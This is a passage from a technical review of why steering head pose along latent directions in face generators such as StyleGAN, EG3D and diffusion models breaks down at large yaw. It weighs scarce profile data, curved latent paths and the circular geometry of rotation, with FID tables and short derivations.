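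The comparison consists of example pictures, without a curve of yaw against distance or a failure rate. The same distance may well turn the head further in a model with a wider range of poses, as it does in the Gaussian model when $s$ is larger. This would make the result more impressive, because the retrained models would have looked better at larger angles. But without measured angles, we can't tell how many degrees the extra photographs added to the usable range.

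The face's identity drifted in all three models, and more large-pose photographs in the training data did not prevent it. Wu and colleagues attribute the drift to the lack of a step that separates pose from other attributes. Such a step might not have helped much, since projecting out other attributes barely changed the pose direction that Shen and colleagues found in W.

The new photographs may themselves cause one kind of unwanted change. People in the combined collection tend to smile when they face the camera, and Wu and colleagues say that their models reproduce this pattern. Correcting it would require more smiling profiles and more serious frontal faces, not just more profiles overall.

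The larger range of poses did not make W much more curved. Karras and colleagues' measure of perceptual change over tiny steps was 144.9 for the model trained on FFHQ and 147.6 for the one trained on both collections. It rose to 173.0 after training on the rebalanced set, an increase that Wu and colleagues attribute to the greater variation in pose. These figures cover all changes in the image, so they don't show whether the path for yaw became straighter or more curved.

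Retraining also improved edits of real photographs. Wu and colleagues inverted large-pose portraits from two other websites into the W+ space of each model, using 500 optimisation steps, and edited the resulting codes. The models trained with LPFF produced fewer artefacts, and the one trained on rebalanced data did best. Some of the failures on real profile portraits therefore arise before any editing, because an FFHQ model has no good code for such a face.

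### Turning the camera instead of the code

A generator that builds a 3D head is a useful control because it can show the head from the side without a pose direction. *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chan, Lin et al., 2022) describes one such generator, EG3D. A StyleGAN2 network converts a latent code into three flat grids of features at right angles to each other. To find the colour and density at a point in space, EG3D projects the point onto each grid, adds the three resulting features, and passes the sum through a small network. It then renders an image by tracing rays from a chosen camera position, and another network sharpens the image.

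EG3D turns the head by moving the camera while keeping the latent code fixed. Failures at large angles therefore can't come from a poorly estimated direction or a curved path through latent space. They also can't come from the jump from 180° to −180°, because EG3D receives the camera's position as a matrix, which changes smoothly through a full rotation.

EG3D still does badly at large poses when it learns from FFHQ. Wu and colleagues rendered 50,000 pictures from camera positions typical of FFHQ and another 50,000 from positions typical of LPFF, then calculated the FID of each set. They repeated this for models with different training photographs:

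| Training photographs | FID at FFHQ's poses | FID at LPFF's poses |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 6.5 | 23.6 |
| FFHQ, then with rare poses repeated | 6.6 | 20.1 |
| FFHQ and LPFF | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| FFHQ and LPFF, then with rare poses repeated | 9.8 | 16.8 |

The rise in FID from 6.5 to 23.6 shows that a shortage of large poses can seriously degrade the output of a generator that uses no latent direction for pose. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the two collections, since FID depends on lighting, hair and backgrounds as well as shape. But at large angles, the generator trained on FFHQ alone also produced heads that had no ears or merged with the background as if mounted on a wall.

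Adding LPFF lowered the large-pose FID by 11%. Repeating the rare poses already in FFHQ, without new photographs, lowered it by 15%, and doing both lowered it by 29%. On this measure, how often the model trains on large poses therefore seems to matter about as much as how many different photographs show them. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and colleagues also corrected an error in how the original EG3D arranged its three grids. They attribute part of the rise in FID at ordinary poses to that correction.

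A different training procedure can also improve side views without adding side-view photographs. Jo, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *3D-Aware Generative Model for Improved Side-View Image Synthesis*, blame blurry side views on the imbalance of poses. They split the discriminator into two branches, one that checks whether a picture looks real and one that checks whether it matches the stated camera position. They also rendered extra training pictures from cameras spread evenly over all angles, so the generator was trained on steep views more often than FFHQ's poses alone would allow.

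Jo and colleagues report that spreading camera angles evenly during training substantially improved side views. Ordinary training may therefore miss usable information in the few profiles available. StyleGAN can't use the same remedy directly because it has no camera input for generating more side views.

EG3D can also turn a head without changing the smile. Chan and colleagues note that camera angle and smiling are correlated in FFHQ. To let the generator reproduce such correlations, they trained it with a camera position as an extra input alongside the latent code, separate from the position used for rendering. To turn a generated head, they keep this input fixed and move only the rendering camera. A pose direction in StyleGAN does not separate the viewing angle from the attributes correlated with it.

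### Views from behind

Extending the range to the back of the head requires more than photographs. To train their generator PanoHead, An and colleagues combined FFHQ with 4,000 pictures of the backs of heads and 15,000 other large-pose pictures, with yaws from 60° to 180°. The added pictures were hard to prepare because landmark detectors fail on side and back views. The researchers used a general detector to locate each head and WHENet to roughly estimate its angle, then let the generator adjust the camera positions during training.

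An and colleagues also trained older generators on the same collection, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of the design. Three of them, GRAF, GIRAFFE HD and StyleSDF, build three-dimensional scenes but are not given the camera angle of each photograph. None of the three turned heads far enough to show the back, although the training pictures included that view. An and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to learn a scene's shape from views all round it without camera labels. StyleGAN has no camera labels either, so adding views from behind to its training data might not be enough for a pose direction to reach them.

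EG3D uses camera labels and can render the back of the head, but it often draws a second face there. This mistake is easy to make because EG3D stores features in three grids, and a point on the nose and a point on the back of the head can project to the same place on the front-facing grid and share a feature. The front has far more training pictures, so its features dominate. PanoHead replaces each grid with a stack of grids at different depths, which lets the front and back use different features.

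With these and other changes, PanoHead reduced the FID for back views from EG3D's 50.4 to 40.9, and for front views from 6.6 to 5.4. Both generators learned from the same photographs, so the reduction of about a fifth for back views came from better design. The FID for back views is still much higher than for front views, possibly because there are too few pictures of the backs of heads, the camera labels are inaccurate, or hair is hard to generate.

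Imbalanced data can also lead a generator to draw faces on the back of the head. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *SphereHead* that early in training, discriminators mainly assess whether a picture looks good and give little weight to whether it matches the camera position. Generators learn faces better than any other part of the head, so a face drawn on the back of the head scores better than poorly drawn hair. To prevent this, the researchers trained the discriminator to reject real photographs paired with the wrong camera positions. They also replaced the flat grids with spherical ones and collected new photographs from all sides, bringing the training set to 180,000 images.

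The shape of the grids matters less than these artefacts suggest. *HyPlaneHead* (2025) compares several arrangements trained on the same photographs. From random viewpoints, a version with three flat grids had an FID of 11.52, and one with two sets of spherical grids had 10.28. *DiffPortrait360* (2025), which uses a diffusion model, can also generate consistent views all the way round the head from one portrait, with a separate component for the back.

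The largest attempt to remove the imbalance dates from 2026. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs*, took about 350,000 portraits that were close to frontal and used an image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to draw each person from many sides. The resulting collection contains 11.2 million images, with about equal numbers, quality and variety in every direction. They trained four versions of one generator on it, differing in the extra information that accompanied the latent code and in one training penalty. Their results include these FIDs:

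| Extra information given with the code | FID from the front | FID from random viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 8.42 | 13.82 |
| Description of the current view | 5.90 | 46.24 |
| Description of the person's frontal view | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| The same, with a penalty for mismatched pictures | 3.51 | 3.67 |

The descriptions are lists of numbers from an image-recognition network. In the first two versions, the extra information revealed the direction a picture was taken from, and quality was lower from other directions even though the photographs were balanced. In the last two, every picture of a person had the same description, and the difference in quality between front and random views almost disappeared.

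This is good evidence that large poses are not inherently harder to draw than frontal ones. It also suggests that scarce photographs don't explain every failure at large angles, since the data were the same in all four rows. The experiment didn't test the best version with unbalanced photographs, so it can't show how much the balance contributed.

### How much scarce data explain

A lack of training photographs probably explains most of the visible break-up at yaws up to about profile. Adding large-pose portraits to StyleGAN's training data made the same kind of straight edit produce plausible faces. EG3D also deteriorates at large poses, even though it doesn't use a straight edit. Neither result is conclusive alone, because the StyleGAN comparison is only visual and EG3D generates heads differently, but together they are hard to explain if the pose direction is the main problem.

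It is less certain that a lack of profiles causes the stall. The Gaussian model with missing profiles shows that scarce data can cause stalling, and Jahanian and colleagues found that stalls in shifts and zooms were less severe when the photographs were more varied. But none of these studies plotted yaw against distance for StyleGAN before and after adding profiles. Such a plot would show whether adding profiles moves the stall outwards, and by how many degrees.

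A shortage of profile faces does not explain identity drift well, because the drift persisted in every model that Wu and colleagues tested. Changes in expression do come from the training photographs, but they result from correlations between attributes, which can remain in a larger collection. Turning a head past profile requires new photographs, yet the generators without camera labels failed to do it even when they were trained on such photographs.

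A percentage for the whole failure would be misleading, because the available measurements cover different generators and different faults. For example, the 29% reduction in EG3D's large-pose FID is neither an upper nor a lower limit for StyleGAN, because a larger collection might have reduced the FID further and part of the gap has nothing to do with pose.

Scarce data and curved paths can also act together. A generator trained on few profiles may still learn some of them but place their codes away from the straight line that fits the frontal faces. The occasional profile faces that Shen and colleagues got from an FFHQ model suggest that such codes exist. If a curved path can reach them reliably without retraining, missing photographs explain less of the failure than the LPFF experiment suggests.

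## Curved and piecewise paths through latent space

A pose direction can also fail because the codes it needs do not lie on a straight line. Let $w(\theta)$ be the code from which a generator draws one particular person with a yaw of $\theta$. Near the frontal view,

$$w(\theta) \approx w(0) + \theta\, w'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\, w''(0)$$

Steering with a pose direction includes the term in $\theta$ but omits the term in $\theta^2$, which describes how the path bends. As an invented example, suppose the correct latent code moves forward by 1 unit for every 10° of yaw and sideways by 0.05 times the square of the forward distance. A straight line then misses the correct code by 0.2 units at 20°, 0.8 at 40° and 3.2 at 80°. Steering would look right near the frontal view and go wrong at larger angles. A path that followed the bend would extend the range without any new photographs.

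### Bent paths and face-specific directions

A shared direction can fail even if every person's path is straight, because two faces may need to move in different directions. With $w_0$ as the starting code, there are four possibilities:

| Path of each face | Same for every face | Different for each face |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | $w_0 + \theta n$ | $w_0 + \theta\, n(w_0)$ |
| Bent | $w_0 + h(\theta)$ | $w_0 + h(\theta, w_0)$ |

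If the correct direction differs from face to face, using a shared direction causes an error in the latent code that grows in proportion to the angle of the turn, so it is noticeable even at small angles. If the correct path is curved, the error from following a straight line grows with the square of the angle and is easy to overlook near the frontal view. When all faces share the same bend, a single curve corrects it for any starting code. A face-specific direction requires a new calculation for each face, but the path can then stay straight.

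Many algorithms recalculate the direction from the current latent code, so the path can both curve and differ between faces. When such an algorithm beats a fixed direction, we can't tell from that result alone which of the two mattered.

### Separate lines for left and right turns

In *Head Rotation in Denoising Diffusion Models*, Asperti, Colasuonno and Guerra (2023) looked for both effects in head yaw, using a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Their model, a DDIM, adds no new randomness while it removes noise, so the starting noise determines the picture and can serve as its latent code. Each code has the same shape as the picture, 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. A separate network estimates the code of a photograph in one pass.

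The method builds a path from the codes of many people:

1. Collect at least 1,000 CelebA photographs with a yaw close to a chosen angle, and find their codes.
2. Average these codes to get a centroid, the middle of the cloud.
3. Repeat this for a series of increasing angles.
4. Fit a straight line through the centroids by linear regression.
5. Start from the code of the face to be turned, move in the direction of the line, and measure the yaw after each step until it reaches the requested angle.

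A single line did not approximate large rotations well, so Asperti and colleagues fitted one line for left turns and another for right turns. If a head was already far to one side, they first turned it to the front. In many cases this gave convincing rotations of up to 30° either way, which is about the range where CelebA has plenty of photographs. *Exploring Latent Embeddings in Diffusion Models for Face Orientation Conditioning* (Guerra, 2023) describes estimating the yaws with landmark software built on Dlib, which misses many large-pose faces, so even the labelled photographs probably under-represent profiles.

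In a longer version of the study, published in 2024, Asperti and colleagues compared the directions of lines fitted to different ranges of yaw. The cosine similarity, which they show in heat maps, fell with each further 10° shift in the range and was lowest between the ranges from −40° to 0° and from 0° to 40°. They conclude that turning a head requires very different latent directions in these two ranges.

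Geometry offers a possible reason. As a head turns from the front, its nose moves one way for left turns and the other way for right turns. But the distance between the eyes in the picture shrinks by about 23% at 40°, whichever way the head turns. A straight line through the frontal view reverses every change when it reverses direction, so if it narrowed the face in one direction it would have to widen it in the other. Let $o$ be the part of the change in the code that reverses between left and right turns, and $e$ the part that stays the same. If mirror images have mirrored codes, $o$ and $e$ are perpendicular, and the cosine between the directions for the two ranges is

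$$\frac{\lVert o\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert o\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The two directions are at right angles when $o$ and $e$ are equally long. This can happen even if the path has no corner at the frontal view, because a smooth curve also has different average directions on its two sides.

Noise could produce a similar trend. Ranges that differ by 10° share most of their photographs, while the ranges to the left and right of the frontal view share hardly any. Even on a straight path, independent errors would make the directions for these two ranges less similar. If the entries of the codes vary independently with variance 1, the average of 1,000 codes has a random error of length about $\sqrt{12{,}288/1{,}000} \approx 3.5$. The effect of this error depends on the distance between the centroids, which the study does not report. The fact that a single line fails in practice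 is therefore better evidence for a bend than the cosines are.

Asperti and colleagues did not fit curves, on the grounds that even a quadratic path would need a number of parameters that grows with the square of the dimension. This is true if the direction depends on the current code. Making it change linearly with 12,288 numbers takes a matrix of about 151 million entries. But a quadratic curve shared by all faces,

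$$h(\theta) = b\,\theta + c\,\theta^2$$

needs just one more vector than a line does. The centroids would be enough to fit it, and it could follow a bend without a separate line for each side.

When the turn was split into more than two straight segments, the face lost more of the person's features with each segment. Adding segments need not cause this loss. If each segment added the difference between two neighbouring centroids, the segments would sum to the difference between the last centroid and the first, and their number would not affect the final face. The extra loss probably comes from errors in estimating each new direction. Asperti and colleagues chose two segments as the best compromise between rotating the face accurately and keeping the person recognisable.

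### Matching light, gender, age and smile

The best direction also differed between groups of faces. Asperti and colleagues got worse rotations when they selected photographs by yaw alone than when the photographs also matched the source in lighting, gender, age and whether the person was smiling. Their examples were faces with strong shadows, where a lighting mismatch is easy to see. They had to label the lighting themselves, as coming from the left, centre or right.

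They then compared directions fitted to different groups over the same range of yaw. Gender made the most difference, and lighting made more than age. Among faces lit from the centre, smiling made almost as much difference as gender. Noise also lowers the cosines between these directions, but the better rotations suggest that part of the difference is real.

Matching attributes quickly reduces the number of available photographs. Three kinds of lighting and three yes-or-no attributes make 24 combinations. CelebA has about 9,100 images with a yaw beyond 40°, and mirroring makes all of them usable for either side, so each combination has about 380 on average, well short of 1,000. The researchers widened the interval around each angle when they had too few images, so a direction that suits the face better may be based on less precise angles.

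The evidence for the method as a whole consists of example pictures. Some faces lost the person's features when turned one way but looked reasonable when turned the other. The method often failed on faces with hats, strong pitch or strong roll, and at extreme yaws the edge of the face became indistinct. The program keeps stepping until it measures the requested yaw, so reaching that angle doesn't show that the path was good.

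### A different path for every face

*StyleFlow* takes the idea of matching attributes further by learning how the codes in StyleGAN's W space depend on them. *StyleFlow* (2020) uses a conditional continuous normalising flow, a reversible transformation between Gaussian noise and codes. A neural network $\phi$ gives the speed at which a point $x$ moves:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \phi(x, t, a)$$

where $a$ lists attributes such as yaw, pitch, age and expression. The point starts as noise at $t = 0$ and arrives at a code in W at $t = 1$. To turn a head, one runs the flow backwards from the face's code with its present attributes, changes the yaw in $a$, and runs the flow forwards again. The noise, which stays the same, stands for everything about the face that the attributes don't cover. Repeating this for many values of yaw traces a path through W, which can bend and can differ from face to face.

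A simplified case shows how the two effects enter. Suppose that the codes of faces with yaw $\theta$ have a Gaussian distribution with mean $m(\theta)$, and that a matrix $S(\theta)$ describes their spread. A flow could then perform the edit

$$w' = m(\theta') + S(\theta')\,S(\theta)^{-1}\,\big(w - m(\theta)\big)$$

If the spread is the same at every yaw, this reduces to $w' = w + m(\theta') - m(\theta)$. Every face then moves by the same vector, the difference between the two means, and the path curves if the means lie on a curve. If the spread changes with yaw, different faces move by different vectors. Either way, the flow has to learn the means and spreads from examples, so for profile views it must rely on very few latent codes or extrapolate.

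*WarpedGANSpace* finds curved paths without labels. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, object to earlier methods because their directions do not depend on the latent code. They replace each direction with a function that has hills and valleys in latent space, and steer by climbing it. *ContraCLIP* (2022), which adapts these paths to editing with text, writes the function as

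$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(e^{-\gamma_i\lVert z - q_i\rVert^2} - e^{-\gamma_i\lVert z + q_i\rVert^2}\Big)$$

The function $f$ has a hill at each point $q_i$ and a matching valley at $-q_i$, and $\gamma_i$ sets their width. At each step the code moves along the gradient $\nabla f(z)$, which varies with $z$. When every $\gamma_i$ is very small, each pair contributes approximately $4\gamma_i\, q_i^\top z$ to $f(z)$. The gradient is then constant and the path is straight, so a fixed direction is a special case of the method.

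Training adjusts the hills and valleys of many such functions until a second network can easily tell from the images which path a code followed. Tzelepis and colleagues found that this became easier with more pairs of hills and valleys per path. The resulting effects included changes in pose and facial expression. However, the training does not reward a wide range of yaw, and a path that climbs to the top of a hill ends there. If the codes for two different people climbed the same hill, they would end at the same point and produce the same face.

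Tzelepis and colleagues report that their curved paths produce steeper and better separated changes than straight ones. Steeper changes mean more effect per unit of distance, which is useful, but they do not necessarily allow a larger yaw before the face breaks up.

Each step can also be chosen to change one feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. According to the survey *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023), a method called Rayleigh EigenDirections produces curved paths this way. Wang and colleagues used the same principle to choose their steps for turning heads.

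### Walks with an endpoint

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization*, use curved paths for another reason. A long straight walk ends at latent codes that the generator almost never received during training, so they designed walks that stop before the image degrades. They tested these walks on BigGAN, which generates images of 1,000 kinds of object.

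Their Neumann walk repeats one simple operation:

$$z_{n+1} = M z_n + q$$

Here $q$ is a steering vector and $M$ is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each entry of the code by its own factor. When all the factors are between −1 and 1, the steps shrink and the walk converges to

$$z_\infty = (I - M)^{-1} q$$

For a single entry with a factor of 0.8 and $q = 1$, a walk from 0 passes through 1, 1.8 and 2.44 and approaches 5. The endpoint does not depend on the starting code, but the final pictures still differ because BigGAN feeds different parts of the code to different layers, and the walk changes only the part that enters the first layer. The remaining parts preserve much of the original picture.

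Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues calculate $M$ and $q$ directly from the weights of the first layer, which outputs a 4-by-4 grid. For a sideways shift, they find the change in the code that comes closest to moving the grid's contents by one position. This requires a matrix that performs the edit on the grid, which is easy to write down for shifts and zooms but not for turning a head, because a turn reveals surfaces that the grid does not contain.

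Their great-circle walk works with any direction, including a pose direction. Random codes in Z nearly all have a length close to $R \approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. If a typical code has no component along the pose direction, moving it 10 units along that direction increases its length to 24.7, and moving it 20 units increases it to 30.2, which is about 11 standard deviations too long. The great-circle walk keeps the length constant:

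$$z(\varphi) = R\,(u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi)$$

where $v$ is the pose direction with length 1, $u$ is the part of the starting code at right angles to $v$, scaled to length 1, and $\varphi$ is the angle travelled round the circle. The walk ends at $\varphi = 90°$, where the code is $Rv$. Beyond that point the component along $v$ decreases again.

### What a great circle does to yaw

Going round a circle in latent space does not turn the head full circle. The component of $z(\varphi)$ along the pose direction is $R \sin\varphi$. If yaw is proportional to this component, then

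$$\theta(\varphi) = A \sin\varphi$$

where $A$ is the yaw at the endpoint. For an invented value of $A = 60°$, one complete circuit gives:

| Angle round the circle | 0° | 30° | 90° | 150° | 180° | 270° | 360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw of the head | 0° | 30° | 60° | 30° | 0° | −60° | 0° |

The head turns to one side, returns to the front, turns to the other side and returns again. The back of the head never appears. Halfway round the path, the head faces forwards, but every entry of the latent code has changed sign, so the face is probably a different person's.

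Yaw need not be exactly proportional to the component along $v$. As long as it depends only on that component, the angles $\varphi$ and $180° - \varphi$ give the same yaw, so the head returns through the views it has already shown. Proportionality cannot hold as far as the endpoint, because the simple model of CelebA's poses gave about 20° of yaw per unit, which would mean 453° at a distance of 22.6 units. The head must turn much more slowly, or stop turning, long before the code reaches that distance.

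In StyleGAN's Z space, the great circle gains nothing over a straight line except a different pace. Karras and colleagues normalise each $z$ to a standard length before it enters the mapping network, so only the direction of the code affects the picture. A straight walk from a code with no component along $v$ therefore produces the same faces as a great-circle walk through the angle

$$\varphi = \arctan(\alpha / R)$$

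which is about 24° at $\alpha = 10$ and never quite reaches 90°. At the endpoint, every starting face has become the same extreme face, as in the distance effect. W has no standard length, so Karras and colleagues interpolate there along straight lines, and the case for a great circle does not carry over.

A great-circle walk also shrinks the components of the code along all other directions, which can change other attributes. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that zooming in on a dog in this way also moved it to the centre of the picture, because BigGAN draws large dogs mostly in the centre. Their small-circle walk lets only one other component change:

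$$z(\varphi) = z_\perp + r\,(v_{\text{ref}}\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi)$$

Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a direction with little visible effect, $r$ is the length of the starting code's projection onto the plane of $v$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$, and $z_\perp$ is the rest of the code, which stays fixed. For Labrador dogs, this walk reduced the average unwanted shift to 0.01 of the picture's width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other walks, but the dogs filled slightly less of the picture (0.76, compared with 0.80 to 0.85).

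The drawback could be much greater for yaw. The radius $r$ combines just two Gaussian numbers, so it is typically about 1.4. At 20° per unit, a small-circle walk would turn a typical head to a yaw of only about 28°, a range that straight lines already cover.

### Straight and curved walks on BigGAN

Jahanian and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the path for shifts, zooms and colour changes. Each network takes a latent code and returns the code for a slightly stronger edit, and applying it four or five times gives the full effect. They rescaled the code after each step. They used separate networks for the two directions of an edit, much as Asperti and colleagues used separate lines for left and right.

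Jahanian and colleagues concluded that the straight walk was as effective as the neural one. When zooming, the straight walk fell short of the requested size but kept the picture more realistic. They suggest that restricting the walk to a line prevents it from getting closer to the target at the expense of realism. However, the neural walk did come closer to the requested size, and falling short is one of the failures that a curved path should fix.

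The range of edits made with neural walks still depended on the variety in the training photographs. Across kinds of object, the correlation between the two was 0.49 for brightness and for horizontal shifts, 0.55 for vertical shifts and 0.60 for zoom. Except for brightness, these correlations are higher than those for straight walks, whereas one would expect them to be lower if curved paths could compensate for a shortage of examples.

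The study also contains an argument about face-specific directions, or their equivalent for objects. Jahanian and colleagues first considered a network $F$ that chooses a direction from the starting code and then follows it for any distance $\alpha$. Zooming twice by the same factor must equal one zoom by the square of that factor, so two steps must lead to the same place as one step of double length:

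$$z + 2\alpha F(z) = z + \alpha F(z) + \alpha F\big(z + \alpha F(z)\big)$$

It follows that $F(z + \alpha F(z)) = F(z)$. This equation only requires the direction to stay the same along each path, so different starting codes could still have different straight paths. The argument therefore rules out bends under this setup, but it does not establish their conclusion that $F$ cannot depend on the code at all, which would mean that one direction works for every image.

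Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found more support for curved walks. Across 100 kinds of object, with 30,000 images of each, curved walks had a better FID than straight ones after five steps, with only slightly weaker effects. On very long walks, the straight paths ended in meaningless images and the curved ones in plausible pictures. The five-step comparison is not quite even, because the straight walk ended 5 units from its start, while the curved one travelled 5.95 units but ended only 4.3 units away. A code that stays closer to its starting point should produce a better picture with a weaker effect, whether or not its path bends.

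Their study also gives a reason to doubt that Jahanian and colleagues' network is typical of curved paths. The neural walks tended to change the brightness unintentionally, and they turned all pictures of one kind of object into the same distorted image. A badly learned curve can easily do worse than a line. Both comparisons concern zooms and shifts, for which the correct result is known, and neither included head yaw.

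### Comparisons on faces

Choi and colleagues, who measured how W is warped, also compared three kinds of walk in a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, moving codes by up to 12 units. The first kind followed the global directions of GANSpace and SeFa. The second followed a straight line in the local direction at each starting code. The third recalculated the local direction along the way, which bends the path. Choi and colleagues report that straight local walks were more stable than global ones, and that curved walks rarely collapsed even at 12 units.

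This comparison separates the effect of choosing a direction for each face, which helped even when the path was straight, from the effect of bending the path, which helped further. But Choi and colleagues tested the first ten local directions, regardless of what they changed, and did not measure yaw, so a curved path might keep a face intact partly by turning it less.

Curved paths have given mixed results for head pose. Haas and colleagues' curved edits preserved the person's identity better than straight ones, but Wang and colleagues' curved paths still ended in artefacts. A curved path can evidently reduce identity drift without extending the edit to near-profile views.

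StyleGAN's training may also leave less for a curve to correct. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) notes that StyleGAN-type training regularises the curvature of the intermediate space, which encourages straight lines to be shortest paths. It adds that such a constraint might reduce image quality. "Shortest" here refers to the pictures and not to the codes. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, define a geodesic as the curve between two points that has the least length after the generator has converted it into images. With the Jacobian $J$ from the Taylor expansion, that length is

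$$L = \int_0^1 \lVert J(w(t))\, \dot{w}(t)\rVert \, dt$$

where $\dot{w}(t)$ is the velocity along the path.

Another kind of geodesic avoids improbable codes. In a two-dimensional example, *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) shows that a straight path between two likely points drops almost to zero probability, while the geodesic stays in denser regions. If one already had codes for the same person from the front and in profile, such a geodesic could provide a better route through the angles between them. Finding the profile code is harder than filling in those angles, and the geodesic needs that code as an input.

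Some newer systems do not follow a path through latent space. In *SpinMeRound*, Galanakis, Lattas and colleagues (2025) generate portraits from new viewpoints with a multi-view diffusion model. They observe that most current methods still work only within limited angles, mainly near the front, although many of them do not steer along a line in latent space.

The bends in the path may also be connected to the scarcity of training photographs. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) studied sudden jumps that occur when editing images with latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the picture. In ordinary generation, strong curvature accompanied fine detail. When they pushed the models outside their usual range, extreme curvature appeared instead at unstable boundaries between different kinds of content. If face generators behave similarly, the path to profile bends most sharply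 where training photographs were rarest. Adding profile photographs to the training data would then straighten the path as well as improve the pictures. An algorithm that follows the bend would have to work where the generator is least reliable.

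## What a straight line can and cannot represent of a full turn

Yaw is an angle, so a head that keeps turning comes back to where it started, while a point that keeps moving along a straight line never does. If this is why pose directions fail, it would not be enough to add photographs of missing profiles or to use a curved path that follows a bend in the latent space.

### From a circle to a line

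The mismatch is easiest to prove for reading an angle. Suppose that a program looks at a picture of a head with yaw $\theta$ and returns a single number, $f(\theta)$. The argument has three premises:

1. The views form a closed loop, so $f(\theta + 360°) = f(\theta)$.
2. The program is continuous, so a tiny turn of the head changes the number only slightly.
3. Different views get different numbers.

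These premises contradict each other. To see why, compare each view with the opposite one:

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$$

Rotating by 180° swaps the two views, so $g(\theta + 180°) = -g(\theta)$. Since $g$ is continuous and changes sign, it must equal zero at some angle in between, where two opposite views get the same number.

Any real program therefore violates at least one premise. A program that returns $\sin\theta$ is continuous but gives 0 for both a frontal face and the back of the head. A program that returns a yaw between −180° and 180° distinguishes all the views, but its output jumps by 360° at the back of the head.

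Two numbers are enough to represent a full turn, because the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes smoothly and is different for every view. A code in W has 512 numbers, so the space has room for a circle of codes. The limit applies only to tracking a full turn with one number, such as the distance along a pose direction.

### From a line to a circle

Steering moves a latent code along a straight line, and the generator makes a picture from each point. The head's angle can repeat as the distance grows, so a generator could in principle turn the head by 20° per unit of distance, show the back of the head after 9 units and return to the original view after 18.

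For heads, training makes it very unlikely that a straight line in latent space winds round the full circle of poses. Codes in Z are Gaussian, so a code 9 standard deviations from the centre practically never occurs. The generator therefore gets no feedback from the discriminator on images there, and the training portraits include no backs of heads for it to learn from. Härkönen and colleagues report that their head-rotation control, which moves codes in W, works up to about 2 standard deviations either way. Beyond that the picture becomes unrealistic, whereas a line that wound round the circle would keep producing normal heads.

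Objects photographed from all sides leave more possibilities. Suppose that all views are equally common and that the view depends on a single Gaussian number $t$. One solution spreads the circle along the line once:

$$\theta = 360°\left(\Phi(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is again the share of random codes below $t$. The object has turned by 123° at $t=1$, 172° at $t=2$ and 179.5° at $t=3$, so it stalls as it approaches the view from behind. Another solution is $\theta = 180°\,t$, which repeats every 2 units. It also produces all views about equally often, to within 1.5%, so the mix of views in the photographs doesn't rule it out. But the generator would have to learn each repeat separately, from codes that become rarer with distance from the centre.

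A generator can avoid both the stall and the repeats by using two Gaussian numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and letting the direction of the point $(z_1, z_2)$ from the centre set the view. All views are then exactly equally common. A straight line that passes the centre at a distance $c$ gives

$$\theta = \arctan(\alpha / c)$$

with both $\alpha$ and $\theta$ measured from the point nearest the centre. The object turns by less than 90° to either side, however far the code moves.

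Some evidence suggests that the codes in W don't form a thin ring. A ring in the plane of two principal axes would give each coordinate two peaks, near its extremes. Härkönen and colleagues found a single peak in every histogram they show for the StyleGAN2 face model, and almost no statistical dependence between coordinates. They saw similar patterns in their other StyleGAN2 models, including one for cars. These results don't exclude the arrangement with two Gaussian numbers, because its codes fill the whole disc and give each coordinate a single peak.

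### Steps that add up

The composition proof by Jahanian and colleagues leads to the same choice between repeating and failing. For a walk $z + \alpha F(z)$, it equates the code reached by two steps of size $\alpha$ with the code reached by one step of size $2\alpha$. This keeps the direction constant along each path, but not, as they concluded, the same for all paths. For example, let the third entry $t$ of a three-number code set the direction:

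$$F(u, v, t) = (\cos t, \sin t, 0)$$

Moving along $F$ never changes $t$, so every path is straight and satisfies the equation. Codes with different values of $t$ still move in different directions.

The proof has another gap, which matters for a full turn. Training compares pictures, but the equation is about codes, and equal pictures imply equal codes only if the generator never produces the same picture from two different codes. If $\alpha$ is in degrees, a full turn requires $z + 360F(z)$ to give the same picture as $z$, although the two codes differ. A walk of this form can therefore complete the circle only if the generator produces the same picture from different codes, in which case the proof no longer holds.

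Jahanian and colleagues' neural walks avoid the equation by taking steps of one fixed size, which lets the path bend. The path can also return to its starting point, as it would after 36 steps if each step rotated two entries of the code by 10°. The researchers did not try a full turn. Their target rotations went only to 45° either way, and for rotation in depth they tilted the flat picture, which has no sides or back. Even within that range, the generated pictures turned less than the target.

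### A circle and its tangent

A simple model shows what happens if the codes for a turning head do lie on a circle. Put the code for yaw $\theta$ at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that the frontal view is at $(1, 0)$. A pose direction fitted near the frontal view points along the tangent there, which is straight up. To turn the head by $\theta$, steering moves the code a distance $\theta$, in radians, along this tangent, to the point $(1, \theta)$. Seen from the centre, that point lies at an angle of $\arctan\theta$ and a distance of $\sqrt{1 + \theta^2}$:

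| Intended turn | Actual turn | Excess distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 15° | 3% |
| 30° | 28° | 13% |
| 45° | 38° | 27% |
| 60° | 46° | 45% |
| 90° | 58° | 86% |
| 180° | 72° | 230% |

For small turns, the angle falls short by about $\theta^3/3$, and the distance is too large by about $\theta^2/2$. Steering therefore looks accurate near the frontal view, and the code leaves the circle well before the angle is visibly wrong. When the intended turn is 30°, the head is only 2° short, but its code is already 13% too far out.

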